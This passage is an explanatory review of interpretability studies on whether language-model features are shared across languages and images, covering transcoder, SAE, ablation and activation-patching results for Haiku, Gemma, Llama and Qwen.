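Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, measured this overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. They then calculated the overlap for each pair of languages at each layer and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

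The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE and has 30 million features across all of Haiku's layers. An SAE learns to reconstruct an activation from itself, while a transcoder learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons from their input. Researchers can therefore use a transcoder's features to trace how one step of a computation leads to the next.

Haiku's features at the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared much more. This makes sense if the early layers convert words into concepts and the late layers convert concepts back into words. Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, particularly between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, which have no alphabet in common. Anthropic reports in its summary of the research that the proportion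 of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

The result supports the 2024 claim that many features are multilingual. It is stronger evidence than the Wikipedia test because the researchers did not choose which features to count. The English–Chinese result is the most useful part because texts in these two languages share few tokens, so matching strings of letters can explain little of the overlap.

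The claim also covers only the middle of Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues took all their activations and where the Haiku results suggest that sharing is greatest. A dictionary for Sonnet's first or last layers might have contained far fewer multilingual features.

The overlap measure does not show whether each feature has one meaning. A feature that fired on both bridges and palace gates in English, French and Chinese would raise the overlap between translations as much as one that fired only on bridges.

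### Swapping the concept and the language separately

A feature can fire in two languages without affecting what the model writes in either. Lindsey and colleagues examined whether shared features affect the output, using prompts in English, French and Chinese that ask for the opposite of "small". Haiku seemed to combine information about the idea of smallness, the task of finding an opposite, and the language of the answer.

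The researchers identified 27 features in the parts of this computation that they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 (74%) fired on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) were among the most influential features for all three. The 2024 team had similarly found that in Sonnet, the features that fired most strongly were often not the ones whose removal had the largest effect.

The researchers then replaced one kind of information at a time, using groups of related features.

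| Features removed | Features added | Position | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an opposite | Finding a synonym, from an English prompt | Last token, middle layers | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Small size | Heat, from an English prompt | The word for "small", early layers | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| The prompt's language | Another language | Last token, first few layers | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

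These swaps support a part of the multilingual claim that the 2024 steering experiments, which used only English text and code, did not test. In Haiku, features found with an English prompt had the expected effect in French and Chinese, so the model's later layers must be able to use the same directions in all three languages.

The synonym swap needed six times the strength that the features had on the synonym prompt, so it is more like the strong clamping of the bridge feature than ordinary use. But it began to work at about four times that strength in every language. If the features were essentially English, we would expect French and Chinese to need higher strengths.

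Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. But they did select the prompts. They estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples a biased sample. The swaps changed whole groups of features, so they don't show that any single feature would have been enough to produce the effects.

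English still has a special role in Haiku. The multilingual features for saying "large" act more directly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Producing those equivalents depends more on additional features for the output language. If Sonnet works the same way, clamping its bridge feature in a Korean conversation might produce the bridge's English name more readily than its Korean one, even though the feature responds to both.

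### Shared units in other models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the antonym study with the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using neurons avoids the possibility that training a dictionary creates the sharing, for instance by merging separate English and French directions to save features. Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language of the prompt. Tens of others encoded the word's meaning regardless of language, or related information. The language neurons occurred at all depths, with a large peak in the final layers, while the neurons for meaning were in the early and middle layers.

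Sharing between languages is therefore not just a product of dictionary training, at least in this model. A neuron that encodes smallness in several languages may also respond to unrelated things in other contexts, so the result is not evidence that the neurons are monosemantic.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examines models trained on different proportions of English. The models formed shared representations even when no language dominated their training data. This is evidence against the possibility that models share features only because English dominates the data and they process other languages as a kind of encoded English. Altering a small set of frequently active language features in the final layers could also change the output language.

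### Features that belong to one language

A model cannot represent everything the same way in every language, because it needs information about which language to write in. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that carry this information in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They applied published SAEs for each model's residual stream to translations of the same sentences in ten languages, to vary the language but not the content.

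They gave each feature a score for each language:

ν = mean strength in that language − average of the mean strengths in the other nine

A feature with a mean strength of 8 on Chinese text and zero on everything else would score 8 for Chinese. For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, feature 13788 fired strongly on Chinese and very little on the other nine languages.

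A feature can score high for more than one language. If its mean strength is 9 on both French and Spanish and zero on the other eight languages, it scores 9 − 9/9 = 8 for each, the same as the purely Chinese feature. Something similar happened in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the feature with the second-highest score for French was also among the top two for Spanish.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether these features respond only to the words of a language by replacing the final noun of sentences with its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish beginning, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly than the same noun did alone, and activated its own language's feature less strongly. Both effects were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean.

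The Spanish feature therefore seems to represent the language of the passage as well as that of the individual word. A person can state this meaning, just as they can state "the Golden Gate Bridge", so a feature can be specific to one language and still be monosemantic. A lack of sharing across languages is not evidence that a feature has several meanings.

To test what the features do, the researchers removed the top two for a language through directional ablation, which deletes everything in the activation that lies along a feature's direction:

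x′ = x − (d̂ · x)d̂

Here d̂ is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Directional ablation removes more than clamping the feature to zero. In the earlier toy dictionary, the first feature has a strength of 2.5 on the activation (3, 1), so clamping the feature to zero gives (0.5, 1), while directional ablation gives (0, 1).

The ablation made the models much worse at predicting text in the target language but affected other languages far less. In some layers, removing two French features together harmed French predictions more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, perhaps because either feature can partly replace the other. Spanish predictions also got worse in some layers, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the feature that French and Spanish share.

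*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports that 540 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B were each specific to one of 15 languages. To qualify, a feature had to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in its language, and less than half as often in any other. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on the others.

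The 540 features are about 0.03% of the total, but the other 99.97% are not necessarily multilingual. The 10% requirement limits the count to features that are active throughout ordinary text in a language, so it excludes any feature for something rare, such as a particular Turkish idiom, even if that feature never fires in another language.

The study also located the frequently active features that several languages share:

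| Number of languages in which the feature is common | Where most of these features are |
|---|---|
| 1 | Middle to late layers |
| 2 to 8 | Middle to late layers |
| 9 to 15 | Early to middle layers |

Haiku and Llama look similar in their late layers but differ in their early ones. Lindsey and colleagues found mostly language-specific features in Haiku's early layers, while the Llama study found many early features that nearly all the languages share. The studies' different ways of counting features may explain this. The Llama study counts features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which may respond to very general properties of text, while the Haiku measure also includes rare features for particular words.

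Automatic labels can leave out which languages a feature responds to, as happened with two of the English features in Llama's last layer. A language model described one as responding to conversational and narrative fragments and the other as responding to structural elements of formal writing. Neither description mentions English, probably because all the examples were in English and the model had nothing to compare them with. A label based on the all-English passages printed for the Golden Gate Bridge feature would also leave out the feature's response to other languages.

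These studies are consistent with the 2024 paper's introduction, which says that "many" features are multilingual. Given their results, the abstract's claim, which omits "many", looks too broad unless Sonnet's middle layer differs greatly from the layers of these open models.

### When language and content begin to affect the output

The studies so far show where shared and language-specific features are, but not when each kind of information begins to influence the answer. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied this timing using activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. For example, the model might translate a sentence well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese.

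They copied the residual-stream activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. An improvement could come from the sentence's content or just from information about the output language. To distinguish these, they also copied activations from successful translations of different sentences, which carry the same information about language but the wrong content.

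In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying activations had little effect before layer 15. Between layers 15 and 16, it began to make the model answer in English when English was the target language of the successful run. Activations from a different sentence worked just as well, so the switch to English did not depend on the sentence's content.

The content of the activations began to matter one layer later, at layer 17. In a multiple-choice reading test, Qian and Scherrer copied activations from a language in which the model had answered a question correctly into one in which it had answered incorrectly. Accuracy was 22% when they copied at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Activations from a different question gave only 26% at layer 17, about chance for four options.

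The choice between two similar target languages came later still, and the other two models showed the same order.

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Content that transfers between languages became available 44% to 59% of the way through the models. This fits the idea that the middle of Sonnet was a good place to look for multilingual features. But the experiments changed only the last token of a prompt, so other tokens, such as the tokens of a landmark's name, may carry shared content in earlier layers.

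Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the switch to English with SAE features. At the layer where the switch begins, copying whole activations from the right sentence, or using averages over many sentences, switched 76% to 97% of Gemma's outputs to English. Removing and adding three to seven hand-checked features per layer produced English in only 0% to 5% of outputs, the same as with no intervention. Even the 50 best features accounted for only 48% of the squared length of the direction behind the switch at layer 15, compared with 80% at layer 13.

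For closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian, by contrast, fifty features accounted for 91% to 95% of the direction that separates the two languages around layer 24, but changing those features did not change the output language. This failure is less surprising than the first, since copying the whole activation at that layer switched the language of only 6% to 7% of outputs.

The failed switch to English shows that dictionaries can miss things a model uses. Gemma clearly has a direction that makes it answer in English, but a good SAE did not represent it with a few features. A dictionary for Sonnet could likewise contain a convincing bridge feature and still lack features for other things Claude uses. This limits any claim that the whole dictionary is faithful, but it does not count against the bridge feature itself.

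Qian and Scherrer note that another dictionary might represent the switch better. Their negative result is also compatible with the studies in which language features did affect the output. Deng and colleagues measured how well a model predicted whole texts, and the cross-layer transcoder study intervened in the final layers. Qian and Scherrer changed a single token at a single layer, so the model could still get information about the intended language from other tokens.

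### How both kinds of feature fit into one activation

Shared and language-specific features can coexist because an activation is a sum of directions, so a Greek sentence about the bridge can activate one direction for the bridge and another for Greek. The swaps in Haiku are evidence for this, since Lindsey and colleagues could change the language without changing the task or the concept, and vice versa.

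This picture doesn't require a high overlap between translations. With the earlier overlap of 25%, 120 of the 200 features active on each text do not fire on the other. Some would represent the language. Others might represent grammar or nuances that the translation changed, and some might be concepts that the dictionary splits by language even though the model represents them as one.

Shared features can also make up a very different fraction of the features active on a text than of the whole dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has 100 multilingual features, each of which fires on one Greek paragraph in 10, and 1,000 Greek-only features, each of which fires on one in 1,000. On average, a Greek paragraph then activates 10 multilingual features and one Greek-only feature. Multilingual features make up 91% of the active features but only 9% of the dictionary.

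The Haiku study measured the first kind of fraction, so it doesn't show what share of all features is multilingual. The 2024 claim about "many" features could refer to either kind. Frequently active features matter more for understanding how a model processes ordinary text, while rare ones matter more for judging a feature drawn at random from the dictionary.

### Text-trained dictionaries on pictures in an open model

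There is less evidence for images. Venhoff and colleagues ran text-trained SAEs on pictures at every layer of their small model. They could use SAEs that other researchers had trained for its language model, Gemma 2 2B, because they had trained only the adapter and left the language model's weights unchanged.

They took three measurements at the image positions of each layer:

- **Reconstruction error**, the squared distance between an activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it, averaged over the picture's 256 positions.
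- **Sparsity**, the fraction of the dictionary's features that fire. If an unusually large number fire, the SAE may be piecing together an unfamiliar activation from many poorly fitting features.
- **Semantic match**, the fraction of pictures for which at least one of the three strongest features had a description that matched something in the picture. The language model GPT-4o judged the matches, after the researchers had removed overactive features.

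The researchers measured error and sparsity on 5,000 examples and semantic match on 1,000. As a baseline, they wrote out the relevant information about each picture as text and ran that text through the same language model.

In the middle-to-late layers, the reconstruction error and the number of active features fell, while the semantic match rose steeply. All three leveled off around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the model has fully mapped pictures onto its text features by this point, but that the two are still misaligned in earlier layers.

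This supports the 2024 claim that features learned from text can respond to the right pictures. It is also a broader test than the 2024 paper's image examples, because it covers 1,000 examples from an existing dataset instead of pictures that researchers chose for particular features.

The result for the middle of the model is less encouraging. Layer 18 is 69% of the way through Gemma, whereas the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on photographs halfway through Sonnet. Claude may align pictures with text earlier because Anthropic could train the language model itself on pictures, while Gemma's early layers could not adapt. The features Anthropic displayed may also have been unusually well aligned, with most other features at Sonnet's middle layer working less well on pictures.

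Gemma had no separate directions for pictures and, because it was frozen, could not develop any, so the adapter had to use directions that already worked for text. The experiment shows that a model can process pictures through its text features and still answer questions about them. The model was right 73% of the time on POPE, a yes/no test of whether a picture contains an object. Because the adapter had no alternative, the experiment doesn't show that a model trained freely on both pictures and text would share its features between them.

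The semantic match is also a lenient test, because only one of the three descriptions has to fit. If each description had a 10% chance of matching a random picture, at least one of the three would match about 27% of the time. Comparing each picture with the descriptions for a different picture would provide the missing baseline, as unrelated paragraphs do for translations.

Even a perfect match rate would not show that the features are monosemantic, because the measurement only checks whether a picture's strongest features fit that picture, and those features may also fire on unrelated inputs. To test for this, researchers could draw 100 features at random, measure their activations on a large set of labeled photographs, and check whether the photographs that activate each feature most strongly agree with the texts that do.

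### Drawings made of text

Anthropic's 2025 work on features shared by prose, ASCII art and SVG drawings concerns pictures written as text. ASCII art arranges letters and symbols into a shape, and an SVG file is code that lists a drawing's shapes, coordinates and colors. A model that receives either of these as characters reads ordinary text tokens, without using a vision encoder.

A feature that fires both on the word "eye" and on code that draws a circle where an eye would be on a face can't depend on the word alone. The model has to identify the circle as an eye from its position among the other shapes. Such a feature supports the 2024 claim that features can be abstract, as does the code error feature, which fires on mistakes in different programming languages.

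It doesn't test the claim about images, because all the inputs are text. SVG files would be convenient for testing that claim, since a browser can render them as ordinary pictures. Researchers could give a model the code in one run and the picture in another, then measure the overlap between the active features as they would for a sentence and its translation.
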